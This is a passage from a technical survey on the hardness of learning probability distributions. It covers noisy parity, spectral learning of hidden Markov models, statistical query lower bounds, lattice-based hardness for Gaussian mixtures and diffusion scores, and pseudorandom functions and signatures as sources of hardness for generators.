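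This works because the evaluator's KL divergence from the original is the sum of two non-negative parts, one for the first 99 bits and one for the label, averaged over x. If the evaluator rates the wrong label at least as likely as the correct one for some x, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, when the true figure is 0.9. The label's divergence at that x is then at least 0.53 bits, the value when both labels get a probability of 0.5. If this happens for a fraction w of all strings, the total divergence is at least 0.53w, so an evaluator with a divergence of 0.053 bits can mislabel at most 10 percent of strings. In general, a divergence of at most ε(1 − H(η)) guarantees correct labels for all but a fraction ε of strings.

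Predictions this accurate are enough to find the secret set. To test whether position 1 is in the set, we take a random string, flip its first bit, and compare the predicted labels of the two versions. The correct labels differ exactly when position 1 is in the set. If 10 percent of predictions are wrong, the comparison gives the right answer at least 80 percent of the time, and a majority vote over about 50 random strings is almost always right. We can recover the whole set with 99 such votes, one for each position.

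A predictor that is right only 51 percent of the time is also enough, because the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool in cryptography, can recover the parity from it. So under the assumption, an efficient learner that outputs an evaluator can't do noticeably better than random guessing once the strings are long enough.

### The missing result for generators

The theorem covers only copies that can compute probabilities, and Kearns and colleagues say that it leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could learn a generator for these automata. Their argument fails for generators because a generator for noisy parity produces noisy examples, which the learner already has in plentiful supply. The generator would help only if the learner could extract the secret from its circuit.

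Generating labelled examples can be easier than labelling them. Suppose each number from the hidden-coin construction is labelled as a residue or a non-residue. Under the same assumption as before, no efficient learner can label new numbers. But a learner that has seen one non-residue z can generate labelled examples by picking the label first, then outputting a random square for "residue" or z times a random square for "non-residue".

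No one seems to have a similar trick for noisy parity. The obvious attempt, adding stored examples in pairs, raises the error rate of the labels from 10 percent to 18 percent. The copier would also need about 2^50 stored examples to have enough pairs to cover 2^99 strings.

Later work has not settled the question. *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* lists what follows for the matching distributions when a class of functions is hard to learn. If the labels are short, learning an evaluator for these distributions is hard. Learning a generator is "not necessarily hard" for one-bit labels, and whether it is hard for longer labels is unknown. These results assume correct labels, so they do not cover the noisy case. *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* extends the noisy parity theorem to measurements of a simple kind of quantum system, again only for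 evaluators, and states that an efficient way to learn a generator might exist.

The gap matters little for copies of language models. An autoregressive copy is also an evaluator, so the theorem applies to it directly. The theorem also covers a copy that reveals no probabilities but can continue a prefix, because one can give it a new string x, sample the label 50 times, and take the majority. This works even if the copy produces hidden reasoning before each answer, as long as its answers are close to the original's for most prefixes. The argument excludes only copies that produce whole strings and accept no prefix.

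### The best known algorithms

A laptop can solve the 99-bit case. All the labels in a batch of 99 examples are correct with probability 0.9^99, or about 1 in 34,000. So a learner can keep drawing fresh batches of independent equations, solve each one by elimination, and test the resulting set on a few hundred other examples. The true set agrees with about 90 percent of the labels, and a wrong one agrees with about half. But at 1,000 bits, only one batch in 6 × 10^45 is free of errors. The assumption is about how fast the work grows with the number of bits, so it does not rule out solving a particular small case.

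Blum and colleagues found a method whose running time grows more slowly. It is designed to reach useful equations by adding together far fewer examples than elimination does, but it needs far more examples to choose from.

For 99 bits, we could divide each string into five blocks of about 20 bits. We then group the examples by their last block, which has about a million possible patterns. In each group, we pick one string, add it to all the others, and discard it. The last block is now zero in every remaining string. After we repeat this for the next three blocks, only the first block can contain ones, and each remaining string is a sum of 16 original examples.

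If the learner began with five million examples, about a million strings remain, and there is about a 63 percent chance that one of them is 1 followed by 98 zeros. The correct label of that string is 1 exactly when position 1 is secret. The sum of the 16 labels equals the correct label with probability 0.514, so a majority vote over roughly 20,000 such sums, each from a fresh batch, is enough to tell whether position 1 is secret. The learner then does the same for every other position.

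More blocks mean fewer patterns to sort but longer sums. For strings of n bits, Blum and colleagues use about ½ log n blocks of 2n/log n bits each, and the method takes 2^{O(n/log n)} examples and about as much time. (The O stands for a constant multiple in the exponent.) This is better than 2^n but far from polynomial. At 1,000 bits, each block would be about 200 bits long, with some 10^60 possible patterns, so at 10 percent noise it would still be faster to try batches of examples until one had no errors. Much shorter sums usually exist, but no one knows how to find them quickly. A method that found sums within a constant factor of the shortest would reduce the time to 2^{O(√n)}.

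In 2005, Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples needed. His algorithm adds together small random groups of examples from a modest sample to make a much larger set of artificial examples, then runs the block method on that set. The artificial examples are noisier, so the running time increases.

| Method | Examples needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every secret set | order n | about 2^n |
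| Wait for an error-free batch | about n/(1 − η)^n | about 1/(1 − η)^n eliminations |
| Block method (Blum and colleagues) | 2^{O(n/log n)} | 2^{O(n/log n)} |
| Artificial examples (Lyubashevsky) | n^{1+γ}, for a small constant γ | 2^{O(n/log log n)} |

The assumption still stood in September 2026. Kothari, Lin and Manohar's *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (25 September 2026) describes the last two methods in the table as the state of the art after more than 20 years. Its algorithms solve a related task in about the same time. Given strings with purely random labels, they prove that no parity agrees with much more than half of the labels. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) bases a new hardness result on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves noisy parity.

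The evidence for the assumption is indirect. Cryptographers have built encryption and authentication schemes on it, which gives people a reason to attack it. According to Juba, a fast algorithm would also solve many other problems of learning from noisy labels, and the problem is related to decoding random linear codes, a long-standing problem in coding theory. One family of methods, which uses only averages over the data, provably fails on parities, but the block method avoids that limit because it adds individual examples together. Researchers also commonly look for evidence of hardness by showing that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimization algorithms, would need exponential time. Kothari and colleagues show that this is unreliable evidence here, because their algorithm is faster than the hierarchy on some systems of this kind.

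### Hidden Markov models that samples are enough to learn

If noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn every HMM, but many HMMs can still be learned efficiently. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) gives a fast method that needs only the first three symbols of each sample.

The method starts from a way of writing an HMM as a set of matrices, one for each symbol. Suppose the model has m hidden states. Let π be the list of starting probabilities, T the matrix of probabilities for moving between states, and O the matrix of probabilities for emitting each symbol from each state. For each symbol x, define the matrix

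Aₓ = T × diag(probability of emitting x from each state)

where diag puts the m probabilities on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. Multiplying a list of state probabilities by Aₓ first scales each one by that state's chance of emitting x, and then moves the states one step forward. The probability of a string is

P(x₁x₂…x_t) = 1ᵀ A_{x_t} … A_{x₂} A_{x₁} π

where 1ᵀ, a row of ones, adds up the final list.

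For example, a model might have two states that are equally likely at the start and emit the symbol a with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, with a 0.8 probability of staying in the current state at each step. Multiplying each state's starting probability of 0.5 by its probability of emitting a gives 0.45 and 0.10, so the probability of a is 0.55. After one transition, these values become 0.38 and 0.17. Multiplying by the emission probabilities again gives 0.342 and 0.034, so the probability of aa is 0.376.

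The learner can't see the states, but it only needs to find each matrix Aₓ in the form MAₓM⁻¹, where M can be any invertible matrix as long as it is the same for every x. If we replace every Aₓ with MAₓM⁻¹ and adjust the two ends of the formula to match, each M⁻¹ cancels with the M next to it, so the probabilities of all strings stay the same.

Hsu and colleagues get them from tables of frequencies. One table, P₂₁, records how often each pair of symbols appears in the first two positions. A further table for each symbol x, P₃ₓ₁, records how often each pair appears in the first and third positions with x between them. In terms of the hidden model, the tables are

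P₂₁ = O T diag(π) Oᵀ

P₃ₓ₁ = O Aₓ T diag(π) Oᵀ

The only difference is the Aₓ, so "dividing" the second table by the first isolates it. The tables have a row for every symbol and usually can't be inverted, so the algorithm first uses a singular value decomposition to find the m directions in which P₂₁ varies. If U is the matrix of those directions, then

(UᵀP₃ₓ₁)(UᵀP₂₁)⁺ = (UᵀO) Aₓ (UᵀO)⁻¹

where ⁺ marks a generalized inverse. This is Aₓ in disguise, with UᵀO in the role of M.

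The usual way to fit an HMM alternates between estimating the hidden states and adjusting the model, and it can get stuck on a poor solution. The spectral algorithm does not estimate the states, but sampling error can make it output probabilities slightly below 0 or above 1.

The division works only if O and T both have full rank m and every state has a positive starting probability. For O, full rank means that no state's emission probabilities are a weighted combination of those of the other states. The number of samples that Hsu and colleagues' method needs grows with the square of the string length and, in the worst case, with the inverse fourth power of the smallest relevant singular value of P₂₁. Halving that value can multiply the number of samples needed by 16. This number depends on how many symbols are common and not directly on vocabulary size, which helps with text.

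Noisy parity violates the rank condition. With only two symbols, O has rank at most 2, while the model of Kakade and colleagues has 400 states. The first three bits are fair coin flips whatever the secret is, so every entry of P₂₁ is 1/4 and the tables contain no information about the secret. Longer windows help with some HMMs that have more states than symbols. According to Kakade and colleagues, Sharan and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm in 2017 for a class of these models in which windows of about log m symbols are enough. In noisy parity, though, any set of bits that omits the label or one of the secret positions is a set of fair coin flips. With 50 secret positions, the smallest informative table covers 51 bits and has 2^51 entries.

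Mossel and Roch attribute the difficulty to transitions that lose part of the information about the past. In their noisy parity model, the next state depends on the running parity but not on the bit just emitted. The four-by-four transition matrix therefore has two pairs of identical rows, so its rank is 2 and its determinant is 0. If the rank were 1, the next state would not depend on the current one, and the string would split into independent pieces that are easy to learn separately. If the matrix had full rank and a determinant not too close to zero, it would preserve enough information for an efficient algorithm, which Mossel and Roch provide. Noisy parity falls between these cases because its matrix loses the individual bits but preserves their running parity.

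Making the determinant barely different from zero does not make the model easier to learn. Suppose that at each step the model keeps its previous state, with no other change, with probability 10^−8. The matrices are now invertible, but the model keeps its state this way in only about one string in a million, so a learner with 10,000 strings would almost certainly have none in which it happened.

It is not clear how often HMMs used in practice resemble these hard cases. Hsu and colleagues think the hard examples "seem divorced" from practical ones. Mossel and Roch are more cautious, because in many applications the number of possible states changes from position to position, which makes the determinants zero. Kakade and colleagues, whose algorithm learns the noisy parity model when the learner can choose prefixes, point out that any HMM with more states than symbols fails the rank condition.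 The condition therefore allows at most two states when the symbols are bits, and at most 50,000 when they come from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

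## What statistical queries cannot learn

Many learning methods, including the spectral algorithm for hidden Markov models, use only averages over the data. Theorists can prove, without assuming that any problem is computationally hard, that such methods fail on certain distributions. The proofs cover distributions over bits and over continuous data, such as mixtures of Gaussians and the output of small neural networks.

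### Learning from averages

In the statistical query model, the learner submits a function f that gives every possible sample a value between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns a number within a tolerance τ of the average of f over the distribution. The learner never sees a sample, and the oracle may return any number within the tolerance, including the least helpful one. A learner with real samples can answer its own query by averaging f over about 1/τ² of them, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million samples.

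Kearns, who also co-wrote the 1994 work on generators and evaluators, introduced the statistical query model to deal with wrong labels. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, any class that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from examples whose labels are wrong at random with probability η, for any η below one half. The main idea is that, if we write the labels as +1 and −1, noise multiplies the average of "label times some function of the string" by 1 − 2η, and the learner can divide by that factor.

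*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) lists spectral methods, moment methods and expectation maximization (the usual way to fit an HMM) among the techniques that the statistical query model covers. The model also covers gradient descent when each step uses a large batch, because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over the data, and the batch gives a noisy estimate of that average. It doesn't cover gradient descent when each step uses one example and exact arithmetic, because the step then depends on that individual example. It doesn't cover Gaussian elimination either, because Gaussian elimination adds individual examples together.

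### The bound for parities

To test whether the secret set in a parity problem is just position 7, the learner can ask how often the label agrees with bit 7. The answer is one half for every secret set except {7}, so getting that answer rules out only one candidate. A better-chosen query can rule out a few more.

To see why, write the label y as +1 or −1, and let χₛ(x) be the correct label of the string x when the secret set is s. Any query f(x, y) can then take the form a(x) + y·b(x), where a(x) is the average of f(x, 1) and f(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. With correct labels, the average of the query over the data is

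E[a(x)] + E[b(x)χₛ(x)]

The first term does not depend on the secret. The second is the correlation between b and the parity χₛ.

Two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is the parity of the positions in which the two sets differ, which is +1 for exactly half of all strings and −1 for the rest. The 2ⁿ parities therefore behave like perpendicular unit vectors, and b's correlations with them are its coordinates. By Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras' theorem for functions, the squares of these coordinates sum to the average of b², which is at most 1. So fewer than 1/τ² secrets can have a correlation larger than τ.

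For all the other secrets, E[a(x)] is a valid reply. If the oracle always returns it, each query rules out fewer than 1/τ² candidates, and the learner needs at least (2ⁿ − 1)τ² queries to be left with one. At 99 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the 6 × 10^29 candidates, so the learner needs about 6 × 10^23 queries. A training run with a trillion parameters and a million steps makes 10^18 queries, one for each coordinate of each gradient. (This comparison is rough, because the errors in a real batch are random, while the oracle's may be the worst possible.)

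Unlike the noisy parity theorem for samples, the bound applies to generators as well as evaluators. *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* explains why. With correct labels, the distributions for two different secrets are at a total variation distance of at least 1/2, so a copy within 1/4 of the original is that close to only one candidate. An exhaustive search could then find the secret from the copy without another query. The search would take exponential time, but the bound counts only queries, which is also why it needs no assumption about which computations are hard.

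### Statistical dimension

The same argument works for candidates that are only nearly uncorrelated. Let D be a reference distribution, such as fair coin flips. The correlation of two candidates D₁ and D₂ relative to D is

χ_D(D₁, D₂) = ∫ D₁(x)D₂(x)/D(x) dx − 1

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete data. If D₁ and D₂ are the same, this is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far D₁ is from D.

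The statistical dimension counts nearly uncorrelated candidates. It is at least s, for given numbers γ and β, if there is a reference and a finite set of candidates with two properties. Whatever copy the learner outputs, it must be wrong for at least s of the candidates. Among those, any two must have a correlation of at most γ in size, and each must have a correlation of at most β with itself. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a general theorem that converts this count into queries. For any γ′ > 0, a statistical query learner needs at least

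sγ′/(β − γ)

queries if the tolerance is √(γ + γ′).

Parities are the simplest case. Relative to coin flips, two different parity distributions have correlation 0, and each has correlation 1 with itself. Any copy within 1/4 of one candidate is wrong for the other 2ⁿ − 1. Setting γ′ = τ² gives (2ⁿ − 1)τ² queries, as before.

### A Gaussian with one altered direction

Diakonikolas and colleagues apply the theorem to continuous data. A sample from the standard Gaussian in n dimensions is a list of n independent numbers, each drawn from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution looks the same in every direction, which makes it easy to hide a single unusual direction in it.

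The construction starts with a distribution A on the real line that differs from the standard Gaussian but has the same first m moments. The j-th moment is the average of xʲ. We then pick a secret direction v. A sample from the distribution P_v has a value drawn from A along v and standard Gaussian values in all the perpendicular directions. Even if the learner knows A, it has to find v.

To compute the correlation between two candidates, we write A as the bell curve G times a correction:

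A(x) = G(x) × [1 + a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + …]

Here hᵢ is the i-th Hermite polynomial, scaled so that the average of hᵢ² under the bell curve is 1. Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated under the bell curve, just as different parities are under coin flips. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of hᵢ under A. Since hᵢ has degree i, this average depends only on the first i moments of A. Its first m moments match the bell curve's, so a₁ to a_m are all zero. The chi-squared divergence of A from the bell curve, χ²(A), is the sum of the squares of the coefficients after a_m.

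Now take a second direction w at an angle θ to v. Along w, a sample from P_v is cos θ times a draw from A plus sin θ times Gaussian noise. The noise blurs A, and fine detail suffers most: each aᵢ shrinks by a factor of cosⁱθ. The correlation between P_v and P_w is therefore the sum of aᵢ²cosⁱθ over all i above m, and its size is at most

|cos θ|^(m+1) × χ²(A)

In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, and cos θ is typically about 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000. If A matches five moments and χ²(A) is about 1, the correlation is at most about 10^−12. A useful query then needs a tolerance of about 10^−6, which takes about 10^12 samples to simulate. If A matches nine moments, it takes about 10^20 samples. Looking at the data along random directions doesn't help, because along almost all of them the data look nearly the same as a bell curve.

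The proof also needs a very large number of candidate directions. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there are at least 2^(Ω(n^c)) directions whose pairwise cosines are at most of order n^(c−1/2), where Ω(n^c) means at least a constant multiple of n^c. By the query theorem, the learner must then make either a number of queries that is exponential in a power of n, or queries so precise that simulating one takes about n^((m+1)(1/2−c)) samples, with an exponent that grows linearly in m.

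An obvious method is to estimate moments, and the samples and time it needs have the same general form. The lowest-order informative moments have order m + 1, and there are about n^(m+1) of them in n dimensions. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) reports that estimating them all takes roughly n^(m+1) samples and steps, and that no known polynomial-sample method was qualitatively better in general. With unlimited computing time, a number of samples proportional to n is usually enough.

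### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture of k Gaussians generates each sample by choosing one of the k Gaussians at random, with fixed probabilities, and drawing from it. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that such mixtures can be hard to learn, using a one-dimensional mixture that matches many moments of a single Gaussian.

The construction begins with k separate points. For k = 3 the points are −√3, 0 and √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Their average square is 1 and their average fourth power is 3, as for a standard Gaussian, and the odd moments of both distributions are 0 by symmetry. The sixth moment is the first to differ, at 9 for the points and 15 for the Gaussian. In general, k well-chosen points can match the first 2k − 1 moments. Moving the points slightly closer together and replacing each one with a narrow Gaussian keeps these moments matched and makes χ²(A) finite.

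In n dimensions, the result is a stack of k "parallel pancakes", which are thin along the direction v and round in every other direction. The pancakes barely overlap, and about k log n samples contain enough information to learn the mixture. Yet a statistical query learner needs at least n^(2k) queries at a tolerance of about n^(−k/6), even to learn the mixture to within a total variation distance of 1/2. The theorem requires n to be at least of order k⁸, so for ten components it applies only from around 100 million dimensions, up to a constant factor.

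The bound does not apply to spherical Gaussians, which are equally wide in every direction. Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning*, cite a recent algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane that learns a generator for spherical mixtures in time polynomial in n, k and 1/ε, if the centers are not too far out.

### Gaussian noise through a small network

Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders produce data by passing Gaussian noise through a neural network. Chen, Li and Li (2022) ask in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* whether a learner can copy such a generator from its output when the network is tiny. In their setup, each output coordinate comes from a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

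Such a network can produce a Gaussian with one altered direction. It turns some of the noise into a draw from A, leaves the rest unchanged, and rotates the result so that the altered direction becomes v. A ReLU network can pass a number z through unchanged because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). Making A is harder. A function that jumps between a few values can turn a Gaussian into a distribution with the right moments, but a ReLU network can approximate a jump only with a very steep slope, so matching the moments this way takes essentially infinite weights. Chen and colleagues start from such a function and gradually deform it, using a differential equation that keeps the low moments fixed, until the weights are moderate.

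Matching m moments takes a number of units proportional to m and weights of up to m^(O(m)). The weights stay polynomial in n as long as m is at most of order log n/log log n, so the construction matches that many moments. The resulting lower bound is n^(Ω(log n/log log n)) queries, at a tolerance that shrinks at a similar rate. This grows faster than any polynomial, but only slightly. For n of one million, log n/log log n is about 5.

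Earlier hardness results needed two hidden layers and polynomially many units. Efficient learning algorithms exist for networks with no hidden layer, so learning can become hard as soon as one is added. The bound applies to any copy, including a generator with a different architecture. But it concerns the hardest networks in the class, with weights that Chen and colleagues designed to hide a direction. They leave open which natural conditions on a network would make its output learnable.

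### Algorithms outside the model

Gaussian elimination easily finds a parity from correctly labelled examples, and for a long time it looked like an isolated exception. In 2021, researchers showed that lattice reduction could similarly recover hidden directions.

Suppose that A takes only integer values. Diakonikolas and Kane explain how to find v from n + 1 samples. Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions satisfy a linear relation,

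c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_{n+1}x_{n+1} = 0

and the learner can compute the coefficients. Taking the inner product of each vector with v turns this into an equation between numbers, c₁k₁ + … + c_{n+1}k_{n+1} = 0, where each kᵢ = v·xᵢ is an unknown integer. With high probability, only one set of integers solves the equation, apart from multiples of it. The LLL algorithm, a fast method for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), can find these integers. The learner then solves the linear equations v·xᵢ = kᵢ to get v, up to its sign.

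The full algorithm uses 2n samples and handles values that are not exactly integers. It requires the errors to be exponentially small in n, so it fails for pancakes of moderate thickness.

This does not contradict the statistical query bound for hidden directions, which gives no limit when A is discrete because χ²(A) is then infinite. But when A takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, it does beat limits that researchers had proved for low-degree polynomial tests and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, two other families of algorithms. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) applies LLL to a mixture of two Gaussians and recovers the clusters exactly from n + 1 samples, although sum-of-squares bounds had suggested that no efficient algorithm could do this. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the main conjecture about low-degree tests concerns only problems with some added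 noise. Bounds for restricted families are therefore better evidence of hardness when there is enough noise to stop exact algebraic methods from working. Even then, they can overstate the difficulty. The block method for noisy parity takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which for long enough strings is fewer than the roughly 2^(n/3) queries that statistical query learners need at a tolerance of about 2^(−n/3).

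The statistical query model allows a query to use any function, including one that no computer could evaluate in a reasonable time, so a problem that needs few queries can still be computationally hard.

Changing what the averages describe can remove the hardness. *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* considers quantum systems whose measurement results follow parity distributions. A learner needs exponentially many averages of the measurement results, but only about n² averages of quantum observables, which are quantities it can measure on the quantum state itself.

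### Hardness from lattice problems

Ruling out every efficient algorithm, including LLL, requires an assumption. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) takes one from lattice cryptography. Learning with errors (LWE) resembles noisy parity, but with arithmetic modulo a larger number q. Each example pairs a random vector a with a number close to a·s modulo q, and the task is to find the secret vector s. Many encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on this problem being hard.

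The continuous version replaces a with a Gaussian vector y and the secret with a direction v. The learner sees y together with the number

z = γ(y·v) + small noise (mod 1)

If we keep only the examples with z close to 0, then γ(y·v) is close to a whole number. The remaining vectors therefore form another stack of pancakes perpendicular to v, this time evenly spaced, 1/γ apart.

Bruna and colleagues prove that if γ is at least 2√n and the noise is not too small, even just distinguishing these pancakes from a plain Gaussian efficiently would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating standard lattice problems, including their hardest instances. The noise is essential because LLL solves the noiseless version. They also prove a statistical query bound for the noisy distribution, so here both the reduction and the bound are evidence that the problem is hard.

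A good evaluator for the mixture would distinguish the two cases, so learning an evaluator is also hard. The first version of this result needed about √n components. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) reduced that number by converting ordinary LWE directly into the continuous version. The table summarizes known results on learning an evaluator for mixtures of arbitrary Gaussians, where ε is any positive constant.

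| Number of components | Time needed | Algorithms covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | polynomial | (an algorithm exists) | none |
| Growing slowly with n | more than polynomial | statistical query only | none |
| (log n)^(1+ε) | more than polynomial | all | LWE takes nearly exponential time |
| n^ε | more than polynomial | all | LWE takes more than polynomial time |

### Scores in diffusion models

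Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. Training adds more and more Gaussian noise to real data, and the model learns to reverse the process. To do this, it needs the score at each noise level, which is the gradient of the log probability density. The score gives the direction to move a noisy point to increase its probability density fastest. Earlier theory had shown that accurate scores are enough to generate good samples from almost any distribution, but left open whether an efficient algorithm can learn the scores.

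If the lattice assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can estimate the pancakes' score, even fairly roughly. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) proves that estimates with an error of order 1/√(log n) would be enough to efficiently tell the pancakes from a plain Gaussian, which those assumptions rule out. The only difficulty is finding the right weights, since an exhaustive search over directions needs only polynomially many samples and an ordinary residual network can represent the score efficiently.

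Chewi and colleagues extend the result to other distributions by showing how to turn scores into an evaluator. They estimate the density at a point by adding noise to the point and computing the usual diffusion training loss at every noise level. The total equals the negative log density, apart from a known constant and an error that vanishes as the noise grows. Accurate scores therefore give approximate densities at almost every point, although the estimates may not add up to 1. This qualifies Tewari's observation that probabilities are typically intractable for diffusion models. So if the densities in a class are reasonably smooth and no efficient algorithm can learn even such an approximate evaluator for the class, none can learn accurate scores for it. Chewi and colleagues conclude that, if LWE is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the scores of mixtures with n^ε components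 to an accuracy of 1/√(n log n).

None of this proves that no efficient method can learn a generator. A generator would only supply more samples, as with noisy parity. Song notes that a copier could output plain Gaussian noise, which is more than 1/2 in total variation distance from the pancakes, and under the same assumptions no efficient test could tell the difference without the secret direction. A diffusion model with accurate scores, by contrast, would contain information about the secret direction that no efficient algorithm could extract from samples alone.

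Chewi and colleagues list the hardness of learning a generator for Gaussian mixtures as an open problem. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) answers the corresponding question for Ising models, which describe interacting particles that each point up or down. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, then for some of these models no efficient algorithm can learn a generator, even when given all the model's parameters.

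## Pseudorandom functions and digital signatures as sources of hardness

The noisy parity and lattice results show that good evaluators are hard to learn, but they leave open whether a copier could still produce good samples. To rule that out, theorists use pseudorandom functions or digital signatures to construct distributions for which producing even one new valid sample would break the underlying cryptography.

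### Functions that look random

A random function from 128-bit strings to 128-bit strings gives every input an independent random output, so writing one down takes a table with 2^128 rows. A pseudorandom function f_k imitates such a table using a short key k. Anyone who has the key can compute f_k(x) quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the outputs of f_k from those of a random function.

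Kearns and colleagues state the second condition as an exam. An efficient algorithm can query f_k at any inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. It then picks a new input x and receives f_k(x) and a fresh random string, in random order. The function is pseudorandom if every such algorithm identifies f_k(x) with probability at most negligibly above one half, where a negligible amount is one that shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c.

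Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build pseudorandom functions from a pseudorandom generator G that stretches a string to twice its length. The computation of f_k(x) starts with the key k and processes x one bit at a time. At each step, it applies G to the current string and keeps the first half of the result if the bit is 0, or the second half if the bit is 1. *PAC Learning to Sample* gives a toy generator that turns 10 into 0111 and 01 into 0110. With the key 10 and the input 01, the first step gives 01 (the first half of 0111) and the second gives 10 (the second half of 0110), so the value is 10.

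Two-bit strings are too short to hide anything. With 128-bit strings, the tree has 2^128 leaves, and the same procedure reaches any one of them in 128 steps. Any one-way function is enough to build the generator, so pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do.

### Why no efficient learner can generate the pairs

Let D_k be the distribution of strings made of n random bits x followed by the n bits of f_k(x). Anyone with the key k can easily sample from D_k and compute the probability of any string, which is 2^−n if the second half equals f_k of the first half and 0 otherwise. Theorem 17 of Kearns and colleagues states that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn either an evaluator or a generator for every distribution of this size and complexity.

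Suppose an efficient learner did output a good generator. Someone who can query f_k could produce the learner's training data by choosing random inputs and asking for their values. Let Q(x) be the probability that the resulting copy outputs the correct pair for x, and suppose that its KL divergence from D_k is at most ℓ bits. Then

(average over all x of log₂(1/Q(x))) − n ≤ ℓ

It follows that at least a fraction 1/n of all inputs have Q(x) ≥ 2^−(n+ℓ+2). Otherwise, more than 1 − 1/n of the inputs would each contribute more than n + ℓ + 2 to the average, which would then be greater than n + ℓ (as long as ℓ is less than n − 2). Adding up the probabilities of these 2^n/n pairs shows that the copy outputs a correct pair with probability at least

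(2^n/n) × 2^−(n+ℓ+2) = 1/(4n2^ℓ)

The learner has seen only a polynomial number of these pairs, and leaving them out hardly changes the sum. So the probability that the copy outputs a correct pair with a new input is at least 1/(5n2^ℓ).

That is enough for an algorithm to do well in the exam. It draws a pair (x, y) from the copy, names x as the exam input, and chooses whichever of the two strings equals y. It guesses if neither string equals y or if x is an old input. When ℓ is at most c log₂ n, the probability of a correct new pair is at least 1/(5n^(c+1)). This is not negligible, so f_k would not be pseudorandom.

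For n = 128 and a divergence of 7 bits, the copy would produce a correct new pair about once in 82,000 draws, whereas guessing would take around 2^128 attempts. The theorem therefore rules out even poor copies. Fair coin flips have a divergence of n bits from D_k, and no efficient learner can reduce this to any fixed multiple of log n. A similar result is easier to prove for total variation distance. Almost all of D_k's probability is on correct pairs that the learner has not seen, so a copy at distance d must output one with probability at least about 1 − d. The distance of any efficient copy must therefore approach 1.

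This proof works for generators because producing even one correct pair that was never requested breaks the cryptographic scheme, unlike producing another noisy parity example.

### Why choosing the prompt does not help

The exam lets the observer choose its inputs, so the theorem still holds for a learner that chooses x instead of receiving random samples.

The hardness result also holds for a learner with a logit oracle. Each of the first n bits has probability one half, and each later bit has probability 0 or 1, depending on f_k(x). Anyone who can query f_k can therefore answer any request for a conditional sample or a next-token probability with one query. If such answers made D_k learnable, the learner could again be used to break the pseudorandom function. Of the four levels of access, only access to the weights helps, because they contain the key.

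Noisy parity, unlike D_k, is easy to learn when the learner can choose the strings. To find out whether a position belongs to the secret set, the learner requests the label of the string whose only 1 is in that position, repeats the request a few dozen times, and takes the majority answer. Any theorem that guarantees efficient copying through chosen prompts has to assume something about the model that excludes distributions such as D_k.

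### Signatures and outputs that anyone can check

Digital signatures avoid two weaknesses that Risteski and Vuong mention in the 1994 example. In that example, a copier who ignores D_k and outputs random strings would satisfy any efficient judge who lacks the key. The example also stops being hard once the learner has a circuit for the function.

A signature scheme has three efficient algorithms. Key generation turns a random seed into a public key and a secret key. Signing uses the secret key to produce a signature for a message. Verification uses the public key to check whether a signature is valid for a message. In the standard definition of security, a forger knows the public key and may request signatures on messages of its choice. It wins if it outputs a valid signature on any other message. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of winning.

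A distribution can also consist of random messages paired with their signatures. The owner of the secret key can easily generate such pairs. A learner that could do so from samples could forge signatures, by much the same argument as before. But here the learner may know exactly which outputs are valid, because it can check them with the public key and the verification algorithm. Anyone else can use the same check to detect a bad copy.

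Naor's 1996 class of distributions works in a similar way. Learning to compute probabilities is easy for this class, but learning to generate samples is hard. The construction uses a modified signature scheme built from non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### Simple rules with solutions that are hard to generate

In *Learning from satisfying assignments* (2015), De, Diakonikolas and Servedio study a learner that sees random inputs satisfying an unknown rule and must output a sampler for all such inputs. They show that this task can be just as hard when the rule is much simpler than a verification algorithm.

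One of their hard classes consists of formulas such as (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), the same kind that appears in the proof about OR gates. Another consists of pairs of halfspaces. A halfspace accepts a string if a weighted sum of its bits exceeds a threshold, and here a string must satisfy both halfspaces. The third class replaces the weighted sum with a polynomial of degree 2. If strong enough unique signature schemes exist, any algorithm that learns to generate solutions for one of these classes needs roughly exponential time.

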